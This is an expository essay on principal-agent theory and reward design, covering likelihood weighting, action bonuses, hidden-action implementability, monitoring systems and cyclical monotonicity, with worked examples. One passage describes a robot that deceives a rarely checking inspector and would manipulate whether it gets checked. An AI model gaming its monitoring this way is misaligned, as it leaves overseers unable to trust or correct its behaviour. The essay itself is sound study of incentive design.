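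An observer who watched the animal eat could not tell whether it thought the fruit was probably toxic or just minded poison more than usual. As the economist Drèze explains, expected utility depends only on the product of each state's probability and its utility, so choices don't reveal the two separately. His example is a sailor planning to cross the Atlantic as a storm forms. A decision theorist offers him bets that pay different sums depending on whether the storm damages the boat. The sailor's choices don't separate how likely he thinks damage is from how much he would value the money if it happened. Likelihood weighting uses this ambiguity. The principal can't change the agent's probabilities, so she multiplies the utilities by the factors she would have applied to the probabilities.

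Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use an extreme version, with weights of 0 and 1, to make an AI act as though some event could never happen. Their method gives the AI a fixed reward if the event happens and its usual reward otherwise. For instance, an agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads has nothing to lose in that case, so it would accept a bet against heads at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would.

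One example of the method is a robot at a concert that gives people wristbands at the door and later sells drinks at the bar. The robot gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. It also loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human inspector catches it making a mistake with a wristband. Since the inspector checks only 1% of people, the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband and then selling them drinks. If its reward counts only when the inspector checks, it acts as though a check were certain and gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough to drink.

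This method works only if the robot can't influence whether a check happens. If it could summon the inspector, it would gain an average of a sixth of a point per person by doing so, because it earns nothing from anyone the inspector skips. Likelihood weighting in general has the same limitation. Drèze shows why by letting the sailor take on crew, which makes a storm less likely to break the mast. Choices that change the probabilities of the states can reveal a person's beliefs and utilities separately, so an agent with altered utilities may no longer act like one with altered beliefs.

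The formula also fails if the signals are not independent given the state. In the gauge example, suppose the gauge is equally likely to read correctly or backwards, and low and high readings are equally common. Knowing that the gauge reads backwards then gives no information about the state until we see the reading. Both states get a weight of one half, so the agent chooses as it would with U = y. It takes the wrong action after both readings, and the principal gets 0.3 on average instead of 0.7.

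Finally, the weights depend on the state, so in general the utility function has to depend on it too. The fruit problem is an exception. Eating reveals the state through the payoff, and leaving the fruit gives 0 in both states, so the animal's utility can depend on the payoff alone. Rayo and Robson note that the action and the payoff together reveal the state whenever, for each action, the payoff always rises with the state or always falls with it. But suppose the payoff is −(x − σ)² and the agent chooses x = 12. A payoff of −4 could then mean that the state is 10 or 14, and these states generally need different weights.

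### Adding a bonus for the action

If the utility function can depend on the action and the payoff but not directly on the state, the principal may still be able to use an action bonus. Rayo and Robson prove that one exists under these conditions, together with some assumptions about smoothness:

- A higher s or t makes higher states more likely given both signals, and a higher t makes them more likely given t alone. More precisely, it raises the average of every increasing function of the state.
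- The payoff is strictly concave in the action, so each extra unit of action adds less than the one before.
- A higher state raises the marginal payoff of the action, which is the gain from a little more of it.
- If the action has several components, more of one never lowers the marginal payoff of another.

It follows that the target rises with both signals. For a given s, each action x is therefore the target after exactly one of the agent's signals, which we write as t(x, s). With a single component, their Theorem 1 states that the following utility function induces the target:

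U = y + α(x, s), where α(x, s) = −∫₀ˣ E[ϕx(z, σ) | t(z, s)] dz

Here ϕx is the marginal payoff. To find the slope of the bonus at some action, the principal first works out which signal would make that action right. An agent that had this signal and cared only about y would usually want to take a slightly higher or lower action, because it doesn't know s. The principal sets the slope of the bonus to cancel that incentive exactly.

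The proof is short. If the agent has signal t, its expected utility changes with x at the rate

E[ϕx(x, σ) | t] − E[ϕx(x, σ) | t(x, s)]

At the target, t(x, s) equals t, so the rate is zero. Below the target, t(x, s) is lower than t, because lower actions are optimal after lower signals. A higher signal makes higher states more likely, and higher states have a higher marginal payoff, so the first term exceeds the second and the rate is positive. Above the target, the rate is negative by the same reasoning. Expected utility rises up to the target and falls after it, so the target is the agent's only optimal choice.

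The marginal payoff also shows why U = y alone is right for at most one value of s. An agent that cares only about y chooses the action at which E[ϕx | t] is zero. This is the target action only if E[ϕx | s, t] is also zero there, which can happen for at most one value of s because that expectation rises strictly with s.

With several components, the bonus is the sum of a separate term for each component. The proof constructs a path from any other action to the target along which expected utility rises. The difficult case is when one component is too high and another too low. Rayo and Robson raise the low one first and then reduce the high one. Raising the low component would increase expected utility if the high one were already at its target. It helps at least as much while the high one is still above its target, because more of one component never lowers the marginal payoff of another.

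An action bonus can also work when nothing has a natural order. Bergemann and colleagues give the exact condition for a reward that depends only on the action when there are finitely many signals. If the agent responds to each signal in a cycle with the action prescribed for the next, the same actions occur and the bonuses add up to the same total. If this change raises the agent's total expected payoff, no bonus can induce the target actions. Bergemann and colleagues show that a suitable bonus exists whenever no cycle raises the total, which is a form of cyclical monotonicity. For the target actions to be strictly best, every cycle that changes some action must lower the total.

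The gauge example fails this test. If the agent follows the target, it expects a payoff of 0.4 after each reading, or 0.8 in total. If it swaps the two actions, it expects 1.2 in total. A bonus for A would have to exceed 0.2 to make the agent take A after a low reading, and be below −0.2 to make the agent take B after a high one.

The proof also shows how to build the reward. Each action's reward is the largest total gain from a chain of swaps that starts at one of its signals. For a fruit with a bad record, the best chain is a single swap, eating instead of leaving after a faint smell, which gains 0.2. So leaving gets a reward of 0.2 and eating gets 0. This makes the agent indifferent after a faint smell, so a principal who wants a strict preference has to increase the reward for leaving slightly.

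### A worked example with normal errors

Rayo and Robson apply the theorem to a problem in which the payoff is y = −(x − σ)², so the best action equals the state. Each signal equals the state plus an independent, normally distributed error, and neither party has any other information. Let the error variance be 1 for the principal and 3 for the agent.

The best estimate of the state averages both signals, weighting each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The principal's weight is λ = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4, so the target is x\* = 0.75s + 0.25t. If s = 10 and t = 14, the target is 11. An agent that cared only about y would choose 14.

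To build the bonus for s = 10, we first find the signal that would make an action z right. Solving z = 7.5 + 0.25t gives t = 4z − 30. An agent with that signal estimates the marginal payoff at z as 2(t − z), which equals 6(z − 10). The bonus therefore has a slope of −6(z − 10), and integrating this gives −3(x − 10)², apart from a constant. In general,

U = y − (λ/(1 − λ)) · (x − s)²

The weight λ/(1 − λ) is the agent's error variance divided by the principal's, which is 3 here. An agent with t = 14 maximises −(x − 14)² − 3(x − 10)² and chooses x = 11.

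Averaged over all signals, the payoff is −3 if the agent uses only its own signal, −1 if it always chooses s, and −0.75 under the target. Most of the improvement over U = y therefore comes from the principal's information, but the agent's information still adds 0.25. When its action is 11, the agent estimates that increasing the action slightly would raise the payoff at a rate of 6 per unit. It stops there only because the bonus falls at the same rate.

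Rayo and Robson define the agent's autonomy as how strongly the target responds to t, relative to how strongly the agent's choice would respond if the agent cared only about y. Here autonomy is 1 − λ, or one quarter. If the principal's signal were uninformative, the weight on the bonus would be zero and U = y would be correct. As her signal becomes perfect, the weight grows without limit and the agent's choice approaches s.

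When the action has two components and each depends on its own part of the state, the bonus has a separate weight for each component. They use an anecdote to suggest that this is why a hiker on Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are the greater danger overall. The value of avoiding large animals with fangs hardly varies, so inherited information about bears is more precise than anything the hiker could learn on the spot. Whether to cross a river depends on local conditions, so it makes sense to leave that to the hiker's judgement.

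### The felt cost of effort

The same approach gives an account of why some work feels harder than other work. In another of Rayo and Robson's examples, an individual chooses an effort x, which earns σx and costs c(x), so y = σx − c(x). The expected return per unit of effort is λs + (1 − λ)t given both signals and t given the agent's signal alone. The target is the effort at which marginal cost equals the expected return given both signals. They show that this utility function induces it:

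U = y − (λ/(1 − λ)) · [c(x) − sx]

Suppose the cost is x²/2 and, as before, λ = 3/4, s = 10 and t = 14, so the target is again 11. The utility function becomes σx − 2x² + 30x, so the individual feels four times the real cost of effort but also enjoys each unit of effort for its own sake. It expects a return of 14 per unit and sets 14 + 30 equal to the marginal cost it feels, 4x, which gives x = 11.

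The slides for their talk describe how the bonus changes the individual's willingness to work. If t is higher than s, the individual is more optimistic than it should be, and the bonus discourages further effort at the target. If t is lower than s, the bonus encourages further effort. Both effects are stronger when the principal's information is relatively more precise. In the example, the individual stops at 11 even though it estimates that a little more effort would yield a net gain at a rate of 3.

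So the felt cost of effort can vary from task to task even when the real cost doesn't. Rayo and Robson find this plausible, and suggest that a 10-kilometre walk feels easier with a magnificent view than on the way to work. But we can't use the model to predict which tasks will feel hard unless we can measure how precise the inherited and local information about each task is.

### When another agent's choice carries the signal

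An agent can also get the principal's information by watching another agent that the principal designed. Rayo and Robson consider two agents that act in turn in the same environment. The first sees t₁ and chooses x₁. The second sees its own signal t₂ and x₁, but not t₁. Each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the state.

With the same variances as before, the first individual chooses 11 after s = 10 and t₁ = 14. Suppose that t₂ = 16, also with an error variance of 3. The average of all three signals, weighted by precision, is 12, so this is the second individual's target. It can be induced with a penalty for departing from the first one's choice:

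U₂ = y₂ − 4(x₂ − x₁)²

The second individual maximises −(x₂ − 16)² − 4(x₂ − 11)² and chooses 12. The first individual's choice already combines s and t₁ in the right proportions, so the second individual's utility function doesn't include s, and the principal only has to set the weight.

In this model, people who copy their neighbours are using their neighbours' information, even though matching their neighbours' consumption has no value in itself. The more precise the inherited information, the more weight the second individual gives to the first one's choice. Rayo and Robson connect this to experiments by Cook and Mineka, in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey's fear, but learned to fear flowers much less readily. Rayo and Robson argue that inherited information about snakes is more precise. The experiments fit the model but don't measure that precision.

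### What each formula requires

All three formulas induce the target in the example with normal errors, but they produce different utility functions.

| | Matching expected payoffs | Likelihood weighting | Action bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility must depend on** | Action and state | Action and state | Action and payoff |
| **Principal must know** | The agent's posterior after each signal, and her expected payoff from each action given both signals | Her payoff in each state, and how likely each state was to produce s | The agent's posterior after each signal, and the target |
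| **Sufficient condition** | The posteriors are linearly independent | The signals are independent given the state, which the agent can't influence | The target and the marginal payoff rise with the agent's signal, as in Theorem 1 |
| **Utility in the example, with s = 10** | −(x − 7.5 − 0.25σ)², plus a constant | −(x − σ)² multiplied by a bell curve centred on σ = 10 | −(x − σ)² − 3(x − 10)² |

The utility functions in the first and last columns lead to the same choices, because once we multiply the first by four, the two differ only by terms that don't depend on the action. So the principal can rewrite the solution here in terms of the action and the payoff, although matching the expected payoffs generally requires a utility function that depends on the state.

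Likelihood weighting is the only one of these formulas that the principal can use without knowing the agent's posteriors. She doesn't have to foresee which signals the agent might receive or how informative they will be, as long as those signals are independent of her own given the state. However, something has to reveal the state by the time the agent receives its utility.

The formulas also differ in what happens if the agent can't take the target action. Likelihood weighting and matching the expected payoffs both make the agent rank all actions correctly, so it picks the best remaining one. With a single-component action, the bonus in Theorem 1 guarantees the right ranking only between actions on the same side of the target, so the agent might misjudge whether doing slightly too much is better than doing far too little. Rayo and Robson accept this because natural selection would act only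 on the choices individuals actually make. A principal who expects to restrict the agent's options later has reason to want the full ranking.

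## Working out what the reward must be able to measure

The utility functions built so far depend on the exact action and either the state or the payoff. Someone has to measure these, and a measurement can leave out part of what happened. Two situations that give the same measurements must then give the agent the same utility. The less the measurements record, the fewer departures from the target the principal can detect, and the fewer targets the principal can induce.

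Omitting a variable from the reward is different from measuring it inaccurately. Suppose an agent knows which of three diseases a patient has, and the principal wants it to use treatment A for disease 1, B for disease 2 and C for disease 3. The agent has no preferences of its own. Its utility can depend on the treatment and on a later laboratory test, but not on the disease itself.

If the test identifies disease 1 perfectly but always gives the same result for diseases 2 and 3, no utility function induces the target. Each treatment gives the agent the same utility for disease 2 as for disease 3, so the agent can't strictly prefer B for one and C for the other.

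Now suppose the test is inaccurate, and comes out positive 90% of the time for disease 1, 50% for disease 2 and 10% for disease 3. These utilities induce the target:

| Treatment | Utility if positive | Utility if negative | Expected utility, disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.9** |

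The inaccurate test works because each disease has a different chance of a positive result, but it can't induce every target. The principal would still fail if she wanted A for diseases 1 and 3 and B for disease 2, because disease 2's 50% chance of a positive result is the average of the other two diseases' chances, 90% and 10%.

### Nine combinations of measurements

Bergemann and colleagues classify rewards by how precisely the evaluator can measure the action and the state. We can illustrate their nine cases with one of their own examples, choosing a treatment for a disease. A coarse measure of the action records only whether the agent chose surgery or a drug, and a coarse measure of the state is a laboratory test.

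| | No measure of the state | Coarse measure of the state | Exact measure of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No measure of the action** | No basis for a reward | A score for the agent's forecast of the test result | A score for the agent's stated probability of each disease |
| **Coarse measure of the action** | One reward for surgery and one for drugs | Rewards for surgery and drugs that vary with the test result | Rewards for surgery and drugs that vary with the disease |
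| **Exact measure of the action** | One reward for each treatment | A reward for each treatment and test result | A reward for each treatment and disease |

In the top row, the reward can't affect which treatment the agent chooses. It can only give the agent a reason to report honestly what it knows, and the measure of the state limits how much the principal can learn. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agency that asks a drug company what fraction of people a new drug helps, then tests the drug on one random person. If the payment is 1 minus the squared difference between the company's answer and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), the company does best by giving its true average estimate. But a company that is sure the fraction is 50% and one that thinks it is either 0% or 100% both expect a success half the time, so no payment based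 on one test can separate them. With two tests, the agency can also learn the variance of the company's belief, but no finite number of tests is enough to learn its median.

In the middle row, the reward can move the agent from drugs to surgery, but it can't make the agent prefer one operation to another. The agent chooses between operations according to the preferences it already has.

In the bottom row, the reward can depend on the exact treatment. With no measure of the state, this helps only if the agent already cares about the patient, because an agent without preferences would give every patient the treatment with the highest reward. The action bonus in U = y + α(x, s) belongs in this cell when the agent already values y. Otherwise, the principal must also supply y, which requires measuring it. The last cell is the earlier case in which Bergemann and colleagues' designer obtains the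 first best.

Many rewards depend only on a result, such as whether the patient recovers. The action and the state produce this result together, so it is a coarse measure of both and belongs in the central cell. Economists have studied this case the most and call it hidden action.

### Hermalin and Katz's condition

In the standard hidden-action problem, the principal observes the outcome y but not the agent's action x. The outcome depends on the action and on a random state that neither party can predict, but the probability of each outcome given each action is known. The principal chooses U, and the agent chooses x to maximise the expected value of U(y) − c(x), where c(x) is a cost to the agent that the principal can't remove. An action is implementable if some U makes it the agent's best choice.

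Hermalin and Katz (1991) found in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* that an action is implementable if and only if no mixture of the other actions produces the same probabilities of outcomes with lower expected disutility for the agent.

Half of this is easy to see. Such a mixture is an undetectable deviation that earns the agent the same expected reward as the target under every U but costs less, so the agent prefers at least one of the actions in it to the target. The other half is that the target can be induced whenever no such mixture exists, which Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, calls the surprising part. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, derive it from the linear programme that finds the cheapest rewards for a given action. If the programme has no solution, its dual gives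 the weights of a lower-cost mixture.

Hermalin and Katz's condition allows the agent to be indifferent. For the action to be the agent's only best choice, there must also be no mixture of other actions with the same probabilities and the same expected cost.

### An action that no reward for success can induce

Suppose the agent can make a low, middle or high effort at a task that either succeeds or fails.

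| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the agent | Expected utility with a reward of b for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2b |
| Middle | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5b − 3 |
| High | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8b − 4 |

We can set the reward for failure to zero, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the agent's choice. The agent prefers middle to low effort only if 0.3b exceeds 3, which requires b to be above 10. It prefers middle to high effort only if 0.3b is below 1, which requires b to be below 3.33, so no reward makes it prefer middle effort to both.

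The mixture responsible is a coin toss between low and high effort. It succeeds half the time, like middle effort, but costs 2 on average instead of 3, so it is better for the agent by exactly 1 whatever the reward. So as b rises, the agent switches directly from low to high effort at b = 6.67.

If middle effort costs 1.5 instead, no mixture costs less. The agent prefers middle to low effort when b is above 1.5/0.3 = 5, and middle to high effort when b is below 2.5/0.3 = 8.33, so any reward between 5 and 8.33 induces middle effort. With a reward of 6, for example, the agent's expected utility is 1.2 from low effort, 1.5 from middle effort and 0.8 from high effort.

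We can see the condition in a graph with the chance of success on the horizontal axis and the cost on the vertical axis. The straight line from low to high effort reaches a cost of 2 where the chance of success is 0.5. Middle effort is implementable if its point lies on or below this line. To induce it, the reward b must lie between the slope from low to middle effort and the slope from middle to high effort.

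At a cost of exactly 2, the only candidate is b = 6.67, which makes the agent indifferent between all three efforts. Middle effort then meets Hermalin and Katz's condition but is not strictly inducible. The same is true if all three efforts cost nothing, because the agent would then choose low or high effort unless the reward for success was zero, which would make it indifferent between all three.

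The action the principal most wants may fail the test. In an example from Sekiguchi, the agent's three effort levels succeed with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the first two cost him 0 and 1. Success is worth 5 to the principal, and the agent's utility from money is the square root of the amount. When the third effort level costs between 1.73 and 2, the principal would choose the middle one if she could observe effort, but she can't implement it otherwise.

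The condition also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that judges each action by the worst thing the contract could mean. Suppose middle effort costs 3 again, and the contract leaves open whether it pays 12 for success or 12 for failure. Middle effort earns 6 on average in either case, or 3 after its cost. In the worst case, low effort earns only 2.4 and high effort loses 1.6 after its cost, so the agent chooses middle effort. But if the agent can toss a coin between low and high effort, it earns 6 on average in either case at an average cost of 2, which leaves 4. Dütting and colleagues show that the advantage of ambiguity always disappears when the agent can randomise like this.

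### Adding a signal

A second measurement can make middle effort implementable at a cost of 3. Suppose a sensor goes off with probability 0.6 after middle effort and 0.2 after low or high effort. Any mixture of low and high effort sets it off with probability 0.2, so no mixture gives the same measurements as middle effort.

One solution is to reward the agent with 6.67 for success and 5 if the sensor goes off:

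| Effort | From success | From the sensor | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.33 | 1 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Middle | 3.33 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| High | 5.33 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |

The sensor is often wrong, but it only has to go off more often after middle effort than after any other effort level. Sekiguchi's general rule is that an action is implementable whenever some signal is more likely after it than after any other action. A signal that is less likely after the action than after any other also works, because the principal can penalise that signal.

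*Hidden Action, Identification, and Organization Design* (Schnedler, 2010) extends this to an agent that divides its effort between several tasks. For example, both better programming and more debugging make software more stable. A manager may prefer better programming because it makes the software easier to maintain, but if she can measure only stability, the agent will reach any given level of stability in whichever way is easiest for it.

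For example, suppose stability equals p + d on average, where p is programming effort and d is debugging effort, and the agent's cost is p² + d²/2. With a reward of w per unit of stability, the agent chooses p = w/2 and d = w. The manager can therefore change the total effort by changing w, but the agent will always do twice as much debugging as programming.

Schnedler proves that, with smooth and convex costs, the principal can induce every combination of efforts if and only if the signals identify each agent's efforts, given what the other agents do. This requires at least as many independent signals as any one agent has tasks. The manager can therefore add a signal or split the job. If she employs a programmer and a debugger with these costs, she can pay the programmer 20 and the debugger 10 per unit of stability, and each will choose an effort of 10. Stability is still the only signal,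 but it identifies the programmer's effort given the debugger's.

### Comparing monitoring systems

Often the principal observes only a reading that depends on the outcome. We can describe a monitoring system by a matrix that gives the probability of each reading after each outcome. The principal attaches a payment to each reading, but the agent cares about the expected payment after each outcome. The lists of expected payments that the principal can produce this way form the column space of the matrix.

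Xia (2026) proves in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* that one system can implement every action that another can, whatever the agent's actions and costs, if and only if the first system's column space contains the second's. Azrieli and colleagues had already found that the same ranking determines which system lets a principal learn more about an agent's beliefs.

For example, suppose the outcome can be bad, fair or good. The first monitor shows without error whether the outcome is good, but doesn't distinguish fair from bad. The second reports one of the three outcomes, but is right only 40% of the time and gives each wrong answer 30% of the time.

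The second monitor can do everything the first can. To give the agent an expected payment of 1 after a good outcome and 0 otherwise, the principal pays 7 when the monitor reads "good" and charges 3 when it doesn't. After a good outcome, the agent expects 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1. After a bad or fair one, it expects 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0. The principal can also reward only fair outcomes by paying the 7 when the monitor reads "fair" instead, which is impossible with the first monitor.

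A principal who only wanted to know whether the outcome was good would choose the first monitor. Azrieli and colleagues distinguish data for learning from data for incentives. Noise always makes learning harder, but some kinds of noise don't affect which incentives are possible. If there are only two outcomes, a principal whose monitor is right 51% of the time can implement every action that she could with a perfect one.

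### Feasibility and expense

Monitors that can implement the same actions may cost an employer very different amounts, especially if the agent can't pay fines. Under this restriction, which economists call limited liability, no payment can be negative. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) describes limited liability, or the parallel assumption that the agent dislikes risk, as the second crucial feature of the standard model, after the hidden action.

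With finitely many outcomes, limited liability never changes which actions are implementable, because the employer can add the same amount to every payment until none is negative without changing the agent's choice. In the monitoring example, adding 3 turns payments of 7 and −3 into 10 and 0, but costs the employer 3 more.

We can calculate the cost in the sensor example. Suppose the agent cares only about its average pay, it gets 0 if it refuses the job, and the sensor's errors don't depend on whether the task succeeds.

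| Chance that the sensor goes off after middle effort | Lowest average pay with fines | Lowest average pay without fines |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 3.46 |
| 21% | 3 | 21 |

With fines, the employer only has to cover the agent's cost of 3. Without fines, the cheapest contract using the better sensor pays 11.54 when the task succeeds and the sensor goes off, and nothing otherwise. The worse sensor goes off only one percentage point more often after middle effort than after the other effort levels, so the employer has to pay 117 if it goes off and the task succeeds, and 83 if it goes off and the task fails. Slightly higher pay makes the agent's preference strict in both cases.

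In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) finds a similar pattern when the agent's job is to gather information. If the lists of probabilities for the different outcomes are linearly independent, the principal can obtain any feasible investigation no matter how noisy her measure is, but the cost can grow without limit.

Which monitor is cheaper can also depend on the agent's attitude to risk. In an example from Xia's work on comparing monitors, one monitor is right 70% of the time. Another gives no information half the time and is right 80% of the time otherwise. A firm that can't impose fines must pay an agent that is indifferent to risk 3.5 on average for full effort with the first monitor, and 2.67 with the second. If the agent's utility is the square root of its pay, these figures become 17.5 and 17.8. The first monitor is then cheaper because the second requires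 a larger payment with a smaller probability. Holmstrom's condition for when extra information improves a contract also concerns this kind of expense.

Hermalin and Katz separate the two questions in another way, by considering a principal who sees the agent's action but can't prove it to a court. Sekiguchi explains that if the principal can offer the agent a new contract after seeing the action, the extra expense of hidden action disappears, but the set of implementable actions stays the same.

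A principal who writes the agent's utility function doesn't pay these expenses, so she can assign a utility of 117 as easily as one of 11.54. Only a cap on the size of the utilities would limit her. With the worse sensor, she can make middle effort earn more than the coin toss by at most one hundredth of the maximum reward, but inducing it requires a difference of more than 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and 100, the difference can be at most 1, so she can't induce middle effort.

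### When someone else chooses the monitoring

The employer's expense matters again if a third party, such as a regulator, decides what she can observe. The regulator chooses the monitoring, the employer then offers the contract that is best for her, and the agent responds. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) ask which actions the regulator can bring about.

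An action's welfare is the employer's income from it minus the agent's cost. Some form of monitoring leads to an action if and only if its welfare is at least zero and at least that of the agent's cheapest action. The regulator can't induce an action with lower welfare than the cheapest one, because the employer can always ignore the monitoring, pay a flat wage that covers the cheapest action, and keep that action's welfare for herself.

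In the effort example, suppose success is worth 12 to the employer. Low, middle and high effort then produce welfare of 2.4, 3 and 5.6. If the employer could see the agent's effort, she would pay for high effort. But the regulator can give her a monitor that goes off after middle or high effort but not after low effort. The agent would then never choose high effort, because he would earn the same as for middle effort and it would cost him 1 more. The employer does best by paying 3 when the monitor goes off, which gives her 6 − 3 = 3, compared with 2.4 from low effort.

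If success is worth only 5, middle effort has a welfare of −0.5, and no monitoring brings it about. Under Hermalin and Katz's condition, the employer could still implement it with this monitor, but she wouldn't want to. Allowing fines lets the employer reduce the agent's expected utility to zero but doesn't change which actions the regulator can obtain.

In a 2024 conference version, Babichenko and colleagues restrict the regulator to monitors whose readings are off by at most d places in a numbered list of actions. An action is achievable if and only if every run of 2d + 1 consecutive actions includes one whose welfare is no higher than its own. If d = 0, the employer sees the action, and only an action with the highest welfare is achievable. In the effort example, d = 1 is enough to make middle effort achievable. If the regulator instead faces caps on the probability of particular readings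 after particular actions, deciding whether an action is achievable is NP-complete, so a fast general method would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

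## Correcting an agent that already has preferences

The earlier sections mostly assumed that the principal writes the agent's utility function from scratch, but often she can't. An employee already has his own preferences, and training may give an AI system preferences that its developers didn't choose and don't know how to remove. In such cases the principal can only add a reward, and the agent maximises the sum of that reward and its own utility.

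If the reward can depend on the exact action and state, she can cancel these preferences and then design the reward as if the agent had none. The problem is harder when the reward can depend only on the action, because the agent then responds to its information only if its own preferences give it a reason to, as in the earlier example of choosing a treatment.

### From cycles to rewards

Let u(x, σ) be the agent's own utility and r(x) the reward. We hold the principal's signal fixed, write x\*(t) for the target, and write V(x, t) for the average of u(x, σ) given the agent's signal t. The principal can forbid any action that the target never prescribes, so the agent can only be tempted by actions meant for other signals. If it sees t and takes the action meant for t′, its gain before rewards is

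g(t, t′) = V(x\*(t′), t) − V(x\*(t), t)

The difference in rewards has to offset this gain:

r(x\*(t)) − r(x\*(t′)) ≥ g(t, t′)

When we add these inequalities around a cycle of signals, each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is zero. The gains around the cycle therefore can't add up to more than zero. This is cyclical monotonicity, the same condition we found for action bonuses. If the gains around any cycle add up to more than zero, no reward can satisfy the inequalities.

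Jean-Charles Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that this condition is also sufficient. We can read his problem as that of a seller who sets prices for bundles of goods without knowing her customers' tastes. A customer's taste corresponds to the agent's signal, a bundle to an action, and a price to a negative reward. In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024), Rochet recalls that his result generalises a theorem about convex functions by Tyrrell Rockafellar, who encouraged him to extend it while visiting Paris.

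In the version by Bergemann and colleagues, which we used for the fruit, the reward for x\*(t) is the largest total gain from any chain of swaps that starts at t, where a chain with no steps has a gain of zero. These rewards have to satisfy the inequality above.

If no cycle is profitable, going round a loop never increases the total, so the best chain visits each signal at most once and its total is finite. One possible chain from t goes to t′ and then follows the best chain from there. The best chain from t does at least as well, which means that

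r(x\*(t)) ≥ g(t, t′) + r(x\*(t′))

This is the inequality we needed. Two signals with the same prescribed action also get the same reward, because switching from either one to the other gains nothing.

These rewards can leave the agent indifferent, as they did after a faint smell. If every cycle that changes some action lowers the total, the principal can make the agent's preference strict. Before she looks for the best chains, she adds a small amount to every gain that involves a change of action. If the amount is small enough, no cycle becomes profitable.

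She can use a method Rochet describes to find the best chains without listing them all. It finds the best chains of at most one step, then uses them to find the best chains of at most two, and so on. With n signals, the totals stop rising after n − 1 rounds unless there is a profitable cycle. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) uses the same idea to compute payments in auctions where a bidder's value for the goods depends on what other bidders know.

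### Removing a known bias

Suppose the agent learns the state σ, which lies between 0 and 1, and its own utility is −(x − σ − b)². It would choose x = σ + b, but the principal wants x = σ. If she knows the bias b, she can add the reward −2bx:

−(x − σ − b)² − 2bx = −(x − σ)² − 2bσ − b²

The last two terms don't depend on the action, so the agent's only best choice is x = σ.

The cycle condition holds however large the bias b is. If the agent acts as though the state were higher by d, it gains 2bd − d². The steps up and down in a cycle add up to zero, so the terms with b cancel. Only the negative terms −d² remain, so no cycle is profitable.

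With only a few possible states, many rewards work. Suppose b is 0.3 and the states are 0, ½ and 1. The agent gains 0.05 by acting half a unit too high and loses 0.4 by acting a whole unit too high. The best chain from state 0 takes two half-unit steps, so the chain method gives rewards of 0.1, 0.05 and 0 for the actions 0, ½ and 1. These rewards leave the agent indifferent between the right action and the next one up. The right action is strictly best if the reward falls by more than 0.05 and less than 0.55 at each step, and −2bx falls by 0.3, the midpoint. If the states are d apart, the slope of the reward must lie between −(2b + d) and −(2b − d). As the states fill the whole interval, d shrinks to 0 and both bounds approach −2b.

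The principal can also obtain other targets. For example, the reward −x² − 2bx makes the agent choose x = σ/2. But she can't make the agent reverse its response to the state by choosing x = 1 − σ. The agent would have to choose 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, which requires

r(1) − r(0) > 1 − 2b and r(0) − r(1) > 1 + 2b

Adding these inequalities gives 0 > 2, which is impossible. In the cycle condition, the agent's utility from the two prescribed actions minus its utility from the swapped ones is −2 for every b. A reward large enough to make the agent choose 1 in state 0 also makes it choose 1 in state 1, because it already finds that action more attractive there than in state 0.

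In this example, rewards can induce exactly those targets that never fall as the state rises. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, prove a general version of this result for signals and actions that each have a natural order and preferences that satisfy strict single crossing. Under strict single crossing, if an agent with a low signal is willing to accept a higher action at some price, an agent with a higher signal strictly prefers to accept it. Their theorem also covers agents that value an extra unit of reward differently in different situations. The rewards then no longer cancel when we add up the inequalities, so Tian and Hu instead track the agent's utility from one swap to the next and require that no cycle of swaps leaves the agent better off than it started.

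Cyclical monotonicity also describes efficient matching. Fahli and Galichon (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport in Economics* that when workers and firms are matched to produce as much as possible, no exchange of partners around a cycle raises total output. Here, the target must match actions to signals in the way the agent likes best, given how often the target takes each action. Rewards can change how often the agent chooses 1, but not its preference for choosing 1 in high states over low ones.

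This suggests a way to correct a bias without knowing its size. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) credits Rahman with showing that a principal can obtain exactly the same targets with payments as with honest reports and a quota. Suppose the agent makes many decisions and must take each action exactly as often as the target requires. An agent with a bias of 0.3 would like to raise all its actions by 0.3, but the quota prevents this, and its best remaining option is x = σ. The principal needs to know how often each state occurs, but not b.

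### When it is enough to check pairs

Checking every pair of signals for a profitable swap is easier than checking every cycle, but it can miss a profitable cycle of three or more signals. In this example, the target prescribes A, B and C after signals 1, 2 and 3, and the table shows the agent's own expected utility.

| Signal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | **0** | 1 |
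| 3 | 1 | −2 | **0** |

If the agent swaps the actions for any two signals, it gains 1 and loses 2, so every pair passes. But the agent can gain 3 by taking B after signal 1, C after signal 2 and A after signal 3. No rewards can prevent this, because the reward for A would have to exceed the reward for B, the reward for B would have to exceed the reward for C, and the reward for C would have to exceed the reward for A.

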